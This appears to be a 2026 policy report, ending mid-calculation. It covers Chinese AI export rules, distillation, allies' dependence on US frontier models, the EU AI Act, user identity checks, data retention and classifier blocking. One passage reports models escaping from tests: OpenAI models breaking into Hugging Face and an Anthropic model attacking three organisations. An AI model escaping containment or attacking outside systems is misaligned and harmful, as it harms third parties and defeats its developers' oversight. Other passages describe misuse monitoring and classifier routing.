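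The draft treats hosted use in the opposite way from the US Commerce Department, which in June required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5. The draft's approach also makes commercial sense for Beijing, because a Chinese company that sells hosted access earns foreign revenue, keeps its weights at home and can still switch the service off.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gave three examples of numerical thresholds for deciding which models count as advanced enough, in an article reprinted by Wallstreetcn (2026, in Chinese): more than 10^26 computing operations, more than two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and performance among the world's top ten. The first matches the threshold in the US rule on model weights that the Trump administration abandoned in 2025. The account does not say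 whether a model must meet one of these tests or several.

The top-ten test has an advantage over a fixed threshold: a model stops meeting it once enough others have overtaken it. The ministry has also promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. To apply the test, though, developers would need to know whose ranking counts. The rules on sensitive training data don't depend on performance, so even a small hospital model could fall under them if its developer had trained it on important data.

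The draft is weakest on hacking. The ministries want to restrict AI tools that find software flaws, but a general model that is good at programming is usually good at finding flaws too. Under the draft, such a model would get a licence automatically if its developer publishes the weights. A foreigner might therefore have trouble buying a specialised Chinese scanner but could download a general model that does much the same work.

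### Registration, the part already in force

The bans and licences were only proposals in October, with comments due by 15 November and no date set for a final catalogue. But a registration requirement took effect immediately. Under Announcement No. 48 from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026, in Chinese), companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies until the revised catalogue takes effect. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way.

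A company must register if it sells a technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. It must tell the ministry about itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The company must work out for itself whether the rule applies, but the ministry can also order registration in other cases by sending a notice. This somewhat resembles the US Commerce Department's use of private letters, although the ministry's notice requires registration rather than imposing a ban.

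By 22 October, according to Yuyuan Tantian, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad, so the whole process took at most six days. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so registration gave them no new access. Through registration, the ministry learned in advance who was sending what abroad, which would make a stricter rule easier to enforce later.

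### The government's reasons

The ministry first cited safety. Its spokesperson said that self-altering malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, that "non-state actors" might obtain it, and that China wanted to keep AI under human control. The spokesperson called the revision routine, because the ministries have amended the catalogue several times since 2001, and said it was not aimed at any country. The ministry also argued that other major economies control the same kinds of technology, which is true of at least the United States.

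Safety explains the ban on malicious code well, but not why the same draft covers chip designs and solar panels. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, said in *Global Times* that the catalogue protects China's economic and technological interests and stops foreigners from having China's most advanced technologies "cherry-picked". Yuyuan Tantian likewise wrote that China had mostly been on the defensive against foreign technology blockades and now had advanced technology of its own to manage.

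According to the same account, China judges exports by objective criteria, whereas the United States sorts countries into friends and rivals. This is partly fair, since the Biden administration's 2025 rule favoured allies and the Chinese draft has no list of hostile countries. But the ministry promised fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization easier exports for building up AI capacity, sharing technology and drafting rules together, so China favours some countries too. China's thresholds also don't show how officials will decide on individual licences.

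Chinese companies seem to have influenced the October draft. The ministries began preparing it in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading firms. Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had revised the technical limits as the industry changed and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. The draft's treatment of chips supports this account. In July officials were reportedly considering whether to stop foreign factories from making chips to Chinese designs, but the draft offers an automatic licence to companies that have their chips made abroad. Perhaps the July reports described options that officials never favoured. Either way, the draft does not include the strictest form of the plan to keep the best models in China.

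### Whether Chinese developers publish fewer weights

Most Chinese laboratories still released open weights in July 2026, according to The News International. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each had both open and closed models, so a closed release from one of them does not by itself indicate government pressure. After the October announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax published models, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's newest model was also available to download.

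These releases show that the new rules had not stopped open publication by late October. It is unclear whether developers had become more selective, because nobody has published a count of open and closed releases before and after the talks. A company that quietly kept its best model closed would not appear in any list of registrations. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep a strong model closed, since they can charge for access only if customers can't run it themselves.

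Beijing has reasons to keep Chinese models available abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes their spread to low prices and improving quality. Without them, many foreign businesses would pay more, and some would turn to American suppliers. The ministry says it wants to support open-source development, and an automatic licence is consistent with that. But a licence requirement also lets officials hold back a particular model if they change their minds.

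### The distillation dispute

The US government accuses Chinese companies of copying the abilities of stronger American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Each request can look like ordinary use to the provider.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among them. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

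Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the technique is standard, but that doesn't answer the complaint that a competitor did it without permission, on accounts it was not supposed to have. The Chinese position is at least consistent with the October draft, under which using a model through an API does not transfer its technology. By that logic, Alibaba takes no technology from Anthropic when it collects Claude's answers, and an American company would take none from Alibaba by doing the same. However, officials also talked in July about treating the theft of Chinese AI technology as a national security offence, and they have not said publicly whether large-scale distillation of a Chinese model would count.

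People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither claim comes with figures. A US official has reason to stress a cause that justifies controls, while people close to the developers have reason to credit the developers' own work.

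Chinese models' steady lag of a few months behind American models doesn't show how much they depend on distillation. A company that relied on copying would trail by about that much, but so would a competent company with fewer chips. Distillation also still requires a good model to train and the computing power to train it. Until someone publishes evidence of how Chinese models perform without distillation, it is safer to describe it as one factor among several.

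If distillation is the main cause, American limits on who can use hosted models would slow Chinese developers considerably. If it is a minor cause, those limits would inconvenience many customers for little gain, and chip controls would be more useful.

### How American and Chinese methods compare

The US and Chinese governments share some fears, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. But their approaches to controlling access are very different. The table compares the US measures of June to December 2026 with the Chinese draft and the registration rule.

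| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export law for the June order; an executive order that cites no statute for the review | Foreign Trade Law and regulations on technology trade |
| What is public | The executive order, but not the capability threshold or the review framework | The draft list and the registration rule, but not the earlier talks |
| Who decides | Commerce on export controls; the NSA's director on the threshold; several senior officials on review | The commerce and science ministries; companies first judge whether the rules apply to them |
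| Published weights | Outside the review for now | Registration now; automatic licences proposed |
| Foreigners' use of hosted models | Licence needed for two models during the June suspension | Outside the proposed controls |

China's draft limits are more open than the American method. A company can read the draft, object to it and compare its own model with the stated limits, whereas an American developer can't look up the threshold that decides whether its model is covered. But the Manus order, the travel curbs and the July meetings also affect who gets Chinese technology, and none of them depends on a published technical threshold. American officials, meanwhile, have had to answer questions from Congress and defend their actions in court.

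The US and Chinese systems also affect different users. When the US Commerce Department acted in June, a translator in Nairobi who used Fable 5 lost it overnight. Under the Chinese draft, she could keep using DeepSeek's app as before. But if a Nairobi bank wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers, its supplier would first have to get a licence from Beijing. Inside China, users can choose among the chatbots that have passed the government's checks, and the October proposals would not widen that choice.

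## Allies and other countries that depend on foreign models

Most countries have no frontier developer, so their hospitals, banks and ministries rely on models that another government can restrict. Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses a hosted American model to summarise patient records. If the US government orders the provider to stop serving foreigners, the hospital could lose the model the same day. It could open an account with another provider the next morning, but before using the replacement, its doctors would have to check that it reads French medical notes reliably, and its programmers would have to reconnect the software they had built around the old model. A ministry might also have to run a new tender.

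The June 2026 suspension probably caused little disruption of this kind, because Fable 5 had been available for only four days and Anthropic's older models kept working. But it showed foreign governments how quickly they could be cut off. Euronews (2026) said the suspension confirmed one of Europe's "worst-kept fears". Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said that countries without access to advanced models "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

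Governments had worried about this before June. In February, CNAS (2026) observed that many countries developing their own AI were hedging against the possibility that Washington would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) quotes a June European Commission report that noted the EU's five largest cloud providers were all American and warned of "risks to service continuity". A data centre in Frankfurt still carries that risk if the company running it has to obey orders from Washington.

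### The dispute at the G7 summit

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" that the US government had tried to treat non-American users differently.

French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He said he had strongly urged Trump not to keep the best AI for the United States. According to Newsday, he argued that democracies share an interest in keeping advanced AI from authoritarian governments, and that American AI companies could lose value if they cut off foreign customers at will. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation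 failed. His warning about the companies' value probably mattered less to officials who thought they were dealing with a hacking tool.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took a milder position. She said that letting people and businesses in allied countries use the best models safely was "in our mutual interest" (The National, 2026). She pointed out that the allies' financial systems are connected, so a flaw that a European bank can't find may also harm American banks.

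The allies proposed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied governments or companies use the most advanced American models despite the ban on foreigners. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that several delegations raised it with Lutnick on the first evening. The G7 countries could then use those models to build better defences against rivals such as China, according to the Reuters report in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A White House official replied only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still addressing its security concerns about Anthropic's model, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

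Macron also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and planned meetings with Meta and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). On the last day, Amodei and other AI executives joined the leaders for a working session on access to frontier models, which the G7 Research Group describes as the first of its kind. But Amodei could not give Macron access that Lutnick had forbidden. Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5 on 26 June, for American organisations only, and Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting in July.

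### Britain, Japan, India and the Netherlands

Britain had better access than most allies because its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models. This access depends on the developers' goodwill, and it lets officials study a model but doesn't give British hospitals any right to use it. The British government now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 summit in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

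Japan belongs to the G7, so it would have been a natural member of a trusted-partners scheme. It also has its own developer, Sakana AI, whose head attended the Evian meeting. India took part in some of the summit's discussions as a guest, along with Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. A scheme limited to the G7 would have left Indian banks without access, even those that processed payments for American customers.

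The Netherlands has pursued several options at once. It signed Macron's declaration on AI safety in November, and in December it joined six other European countries to found a research laboratory. Its prime minister, Rob Jetten, and Macron also announced that eight large European companies would work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. For a country of its size, sharing the cost is more realistic than trying to match an American developer alone.

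### Negotiated access and contracts

Negotiating access is the quickest way for an ally to get the strongest model, and it costs little money. But the ally would have to accept American conditions on who may use the model and how. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* warns that such a scheme would sort Western countries into tiers, some with broad access and others with limited access. Access would also remain revocable, since Lutnick would have had little reason to offer foreigners firmer terms than he gave the American organisations on his list.

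In April 2026 the US Commerce Department also opened applications for a programme that supports American companies selling complete packages of AI technology abroad. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the programme's success may depend on whether it satisfies buyers who want more control over their AI. The June order made those buyers harder to satisfy, because it gave them an example of what could go wrong.

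A customer can ask for contract guarantees such as advance notice of a shutdown, help moving to another model or a refund. These may cost more, and a large bank is more likely to get them than a small clinic. They are useful if the provider withdraws a model for its own reasons, but they can't make a provider defy its government. Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued over the June order, said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, but it still lost access. Perhaps the most useful clause would guarantee access to an older model, since Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout the suspension, but it wouldn't help if the US government restricted those models too.

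### Running open models at home

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. It also keeps patient records on site. But it must buy or rent the hardware, pay people to maintain the system and take responsibility for security. It would probably also have to accept a weaker model, although AISI measured the gap in hacking ability, and the gap may be different for summarising medical notes.

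Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* notes that Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, briefly led one ranking of open models in April 2026. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues that Europeans who adopt Chinese models uncritically are exchanging one dependency for another. This is partly right, because the hospital would still depend on Chinese developers for better versions, and China's proposed licences would let officials hold those back. But the hospital keeps the copy it has, so it is less exposed than with a hosted American model. Users also have to check the model for hidden faults, which is difficult even for specialists.

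American policy may make Chinese models less attractive to some foreign companies. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed national security officials because it was strong at coding, cost little and lacked guardrails. In August, the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models. If it imposed them, a German supplier that had built a Chinese model into its software might have trouble selling that software to American customers.

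Governments that want a national model usually start with a foreign open-weight model and train it further, for example on text in their own language. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have all done this with models from the French company Mistral, according to Consensus Drift's blog post *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, which draws on the CNAS index of national AI projects. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, and the country keeps the result. But the result's quality depends heavily on the base model, which the country will need to replace every year or two to keep up.

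### What Europe is paying for

In July 2026 the European Commission invited companies to bid for seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. McNeil reports that the Commission was offering €10 billion and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Each site should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, giving it about four times the power of a typical AI data centre in the EU's existing network of 19. Together, the seven would more than double the network's capacity.

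Stan (2026) was less impressed, reporting in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. The two figures probably differ because McNeil gives the amount on offer and Stan the amount already secured. Dependence on American chips is a real weakness, but it leaves Europe less exposed than dependence on a hosted model. If Washington stopped selling chips to Europe, the ones already installed would keep working, and European companies would have some time to adapt. Electricity is another problem, since it can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China.

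In November 2025 a group that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called on "mid-sized economies" to develop advanced models together. The group warned that countries without their own models or computing power would have to choose "between dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland took up a version of this idea on 2 December 2026, when they launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) says the initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory.

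Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments to EFAI of €800 million over five years, while Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts initial funding at more than €1 billion, which may include the value of the public computing time. Either sum is small for a frontier AI lab. Amazon alone had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by June, about 14 times EFAI's private commitments.

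EFAI has not produced a model yet, and Telecompaper expects it to start work in the second quarter of 2027. For now, Mistral is the best guide to what Europe can build. It runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, but McNeil writes that it has not kept pace with OpenAI or with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. A European hospital could use a Mistral model for many routine tasks, but a bank that wants the best available tool for finding flaws in its software still has to seek it from the United States.

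### What the EU can demand from foreign developers

The EU has leverage that most dependent countries lack, because it is a large market with a law on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of these models, including foreign ones. Its AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be €900 million.

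These powers would not have helped the hospital in Lyon in June, because the Commission can keep a model out of Europe but can't make an American company supply one that Washington has told it to withhold. If the Commission used its strongest power, European customers would lose the model, as they did under the American order. It can, however, demand information. An analyst cited in The EU AI Act Newsletter argued in spring that the Act gave the AI Office grounds to seek some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to offer it in Europe, and recommended adding technical expertise of the kind Britain has.

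The AI Office's first major case concerns models that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later said that one of its models had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

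On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that officials wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

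### Whether the AI Act covers tests

The companies' best defence is an exemption in the Act. As Apollo Research quotes it, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Several lawyers think the Act does not cover the two incidents because both happened during tests.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested the incidents could instead count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Act requires companies with the most powerful models to look for risks and reduce them, which a developer can't do well if it ignores everything that happens before release. Apollo Research argues that the Act may also apply once a company puts a system to use internally, even if it never sells it. On that reading, it would matter whether the agents were only being tested or were also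 doing useful work for the company.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, a term the Act uses for planned trials outside a laboratory. The Commission might argue that a test meets this description once it reaches another company's servers, but the term fits an unintended escape poorly.

On the Act's wording alone, the companies seem to have the stronger case if they had not released the model in any form. The Commission's case would be stronger if the tested models were already on sale in Europe, because the exemption applies only before then. The law is uncertain enough that lawmakers and legal experts were already discussing in September whether to update the Act to cover models in testing (MLex, 2026). If the exemption protects such tests, the EU will have the least power over unreleased models, which are often the most capable.

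### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as first signatories, including Canada, France and the Netherlands, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer lists Sakana AI. Neither version lists India.

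The signatories of the Paris Call promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results and warn each other about serious incidents. A country like Sierra Leone, which can't easily test a frontier model itself, could read another country's results before its ministries adopt one. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as too weak.

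The declaration contains almost nothing about access. It opens with a call for AI that is "widely available to all", but no signatory promises to keep serving foreign customers, give notice before a cut-off or offer a replacement. Developers also commit to having mechanisms for shutting down their models, which is sensible for safety but may be less reassuring to a country that fears losing access to a model.

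Even a promise of access from these signatories would have guaranteed little. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. If Anthropic had promised Macron uninterrupted service, it would still have had to obey Lutnick's orders.

### Whether allies are switching to Chinese models

Critics of the June order predicted that it would drive other countries towards Chinese AI. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, said that much of the world would probably, "at least on the margin", prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). His forecast is plausible, but he made it only two weeks after the order.

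So far, the best public data on governments' choices suggest the opposite. In the August version of the Sovereign AI Index (CNAS, 2026), which tracks government-backed AI projects, most national models of known origin are adapted from foreign open-weight models, and three-fifths of those foreign models are American. Meta's Llama is the most common, with Mistral and Google's Gemma tied for second. Mistral accounts for part of the remaining two-fifths, so the Chinese share must be less than two-fifths. But CNAS cautions that "the ground is shifting".

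The index can't settle the question, because it mostly reflects decisions governments made before June. Poland, for example, announced its Mistral-based model in February 2025. The index also doesn't cover private companies, which can change models much faster than a ministry. CFG says DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models dominate worldwide use of open-weight models. But a company that downloads Qwen may still pay for Claude, so popularity among open models doesn't show that customers have left American providers. Chinese models were also gaining ground before the order.

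Nobody has published records of what foreign customers used before and after 12 June, which would be needed to show that the order caused switching. The suspension was short and the model had only just come out, so it may have changed few contracts. It seems to have had more effect on what governments say and fund, although Europe had announced plans for more independence before Lutnick sent his letter.

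American companies' decisions could matter as much as Washington's restrictions. Consensus Drift points out that Meta may keep its future frontier models closed, in which case many national projects would have to replace Llama. Some would turn to Mistral or Gemma, and others to Qwen or Kimi.

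## What access controls cost companies and ordinary users

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed his letter of 12 June only to Anthropic, but subscribers in Ohio lost access to Fable 5 that evening, as did any business whose software supplier had built a product on it.

### How an order reaches a user

Suppose a manufacturer in Texas buys a sales platform from a software supplier. The platform sends requests to Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and one of its users is an Indian engineer on a work visa. A ban on foreign nationals using Claude has to pass through four companies before it reaches her: Anthropic, Amazon, the software supplier and the manufacturer.

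Anthropic must get a licence for her or stop serving her, but it doesn't know who she is and has less information about her than the other companies involved. Amazon has the supplier's billing details and can switch the model off for the supplier, but it doesn't know who uses the supplier's platform. The supplier may know only her work email address. Her employer checked her papers when it hired her, but it may not know that the platform uses Claude. Access also returns in stages. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

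Law firms told employers to start tracing these connections themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies in June to:

- find every system that could call a frontier model, including sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents
- find out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could use those systems, even indirectly
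- switch off or reroute any connection to a controlled model
- record when access stopped and which model replaced it
- check whether a supplier might keep sending requests to the suspended model.

Some systems switch to a developer's newest model automatically, so a company might have used Fable 5 without choosing it. Greenberg Traurig warned that before rerouting to another model, a company may have to check the replacement against its customer contracts, data rules and industry regulations.

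Much of this work was preparation for a future order, because Lutnick had written only to Anthropic and nobody could use Fable 5 after Anthropic switched it off. The advice would have mattered more if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans, because employers would have had to stop their foreign staff from using it. Mayer Brown warned that the order, read broadly, might also require companies to get licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems.

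Suppliers can make this tracing harder. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) points out that a supplier can turn on a frontier model overnight, before its customers have assessed it. Forrester recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose which models they use and how data flows through them. A multinational can insist on these terms, but a dental practice will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

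### Why a provider may shut everyone out

Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, but even an excellent check would have let many foreigners through. As an illustration, take a provider with 100 million users, 40 percent of them foreign, and a check that wrongly admits 0.1 percent of the foreigners:

100,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.001 = 40,000

The provider would still be serving 40,000 people it had orders to exclude. If the check also wrongly rejected 1 percent of the 60 million eligible users, 600,000 of them would lose access. A stricter check would let through fewer people who should be excluded but would probably reject more eligible users. The provider would also have had to process about 5.6 million people a day to check everyone within the 18 days of the suspension.

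Even a small error rate is alarming because the penalties are so large. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, the maximum administrative fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Baker McKenzie reports that the dollar figure, set in January 2025, still applies because the White House budget office announced there would be no inflation adjustment for 2026. Willful violations can bring criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison each. The Commerce Department can also take away a company's right to export, and can do so temporarily, for up to 180 days at a time, without hearing from the company first.

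The maximum fine for each export violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount of about $375,000, whichever is greater. Twice the value is a heavy fine for a company that ships machinery. In early 2026, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million on that basis for illegal exports to China. For a $20 monthly subscription, twice the value is $40, so the fixed maximum applies, and it equals more than 1,500 years of payments. If the Commerce Department counted each of the 40,000 users as one violation and sought the maximum for each, the fines would total about $15 billion.

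Commerce would almost certainly not do that. Mondaq notes that penalties as high as Applied Materials' are uncommon, and a provider that had honestly tried to comply would have a good case for leniency. But a company's lawyers have to consider what the law permits. According to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, an export enforcement official named Peters called the current maximum fines insufficient and told companies to "follow the law or be prepared for the consequences".

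A provider could comply without a full shutdown by continuing to serve organisations it already knows and that can vouch for their own staff. Lutnick accepted such an arrangement for Mythos 5 two weeks later. It would have been much less useful for Fable 5, because individual subscribers have no employer to vouch for them.

### Interruption and late access

The best-documented case of an interrupted business is Legion LegalTech, the litigation-software company that sued over the order. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company is based in San Jose but has Canadian developers who work from Canada. Legion argued in its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained" (quoted in Business Today, 2026).

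Legion had an obvious reason to describe the harm in strong terms. It must have built most of its platform on older models, which stayed online. Its developers lost a newly released tool for 18 days, a real loss, but it is hard to see how that threatened the company's existence. An order against a model that customers had relied on for a year would do much more damage.

Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos waited longer. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, two months after Lutnick had lifted the controls, it offered the model only to vetted US organisations. Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it was coordinating with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad. A German firm that maintains hospital software could search its code for flaws with Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. But if the firm asked for an exploit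 to test how dangerous a flaw was, a weaker model would handle the request, even if Anthropic had carefully vetted the firm.

### Identity documents and security keys

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. TechRadar reported that the request covered "certain capabilities" and that some users worried about their data. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical government photo ID and a phone that can take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic rejects photocopies, student cards and digital IDs. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

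OpenAI sets out similar requirements in *API Organization Verification*. A person can verify only one account or organisation, so a freelance programmer with two clients can't verify for both. OpenAI says its staff can't override or explain a result, whereas Anthropic allows several attempts and promises to look at cases that still fail. People who fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already had.

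OpenAI's programme for individuals who want fewer blocks on security work, now called Daybreak, requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't qualify. The programme excludes people under 18 and isn't available in every region. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that OpenAI considers other signals of trust, such as the condition of the user's device. The key makes it much harder for a thief to use a verified researcher's account, but a researcher who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

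Users have described on OpenAI's community forum how they were refused access or lost it. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user in South Korea described many failed attempts to photograph a national ID card. The system then blocked new checks, so getting an electronic passport didn't help, and support staff would not disclose the criteria. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a solo developer wrote that verification appeared to succeed but was then rejected, with no second attempt allowed. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, another user reported losing access after more than a month in the programme. Support staff blamed a technical fault and advised reapplying, but the system then marked the user as ineligible.

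These reports come from individuals, and people whose checks go smoothly rarely write about them. But OpenAI confirms that a fault in its process led it to remove some Daybreak users. It apologised and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing they would regain access. Neither company has published how often its checks reject honest people.

Such checks would not have solved Anthropic's problem in June. Both companies accept driver's licences, and an American licence usually doesn't show whether the holder is a citizen. To check nationality, a company would have to ask for a passport or immigration papers, which many eligible users don't have at hand.

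Some ID requests are unrelated to national security. Anthropic also checks some users' ages through a different contractor, Yoti, and says it learns only whether the person passed. Some users can pass with a selfie alone.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

Many banks, hospitals and law firms had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it said it would store all traffic on this class of model for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. Forrester told its clients that the rule overrode their existing agreements and they could not opt out. Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

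Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question until one gets through, or spread a spying campaign over many sessions. A system that deletes each exchange immediately can't connect these requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff can't read stored conversations by default, that only a few approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

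Customers on Amazon's and Google's clouds had to switch storage on before they could use the model, and Microsoft customers with a no-storage setting had to create a separate subscription. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the storage requirement had kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models because of privacy rules, including European data protection law. According to Anthropic, customers complained that if they let a new supplier hold their data, they might have to notify all their own clients and rewrite contracts, and that strict rules govern who can read privileged legal papers or reports on drug safety.

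Forrester also noted that the 30 days matched the period in the June executive order, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now closely related. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the order lets officials examine a new model before release but gives them no right to read customers' conversations. Officials can still seek stored data through legal process, but they can't get data that a company has already deleted.

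On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, Anthropic's software scans them for misuse, and any warning goes to the customer. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 companies helped design the system, and Anthropic consulted every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without having their records stored.

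The new system moves some of the work to customers. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that they must now staff the alert queue. A law firm with three partners has no security department to do this, as Wells Fargo does. If the firm isn't eligible for the system, the 30-day rule still applies to it, even for Fable 5.2.

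In August, OpenAI began testing its own system for detecting patterns of misuse, which suggests that companies could look for them without mandatory storage. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without revealing the conversation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published results showing whether these private systems catch as much misuse as ordinary storage does.

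### Harmless requests that a filter blocks

Fable 5's classifiers passed requests flagged for hacking, biology, chemistry or suspected distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that at launch they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Nearly all of this burden probably falls on people who mean no harm.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the classifiers flag 5 percent of a million sessions and that one session in 10,000 is real misuse. Even if they catch every case of misuse, the result is:

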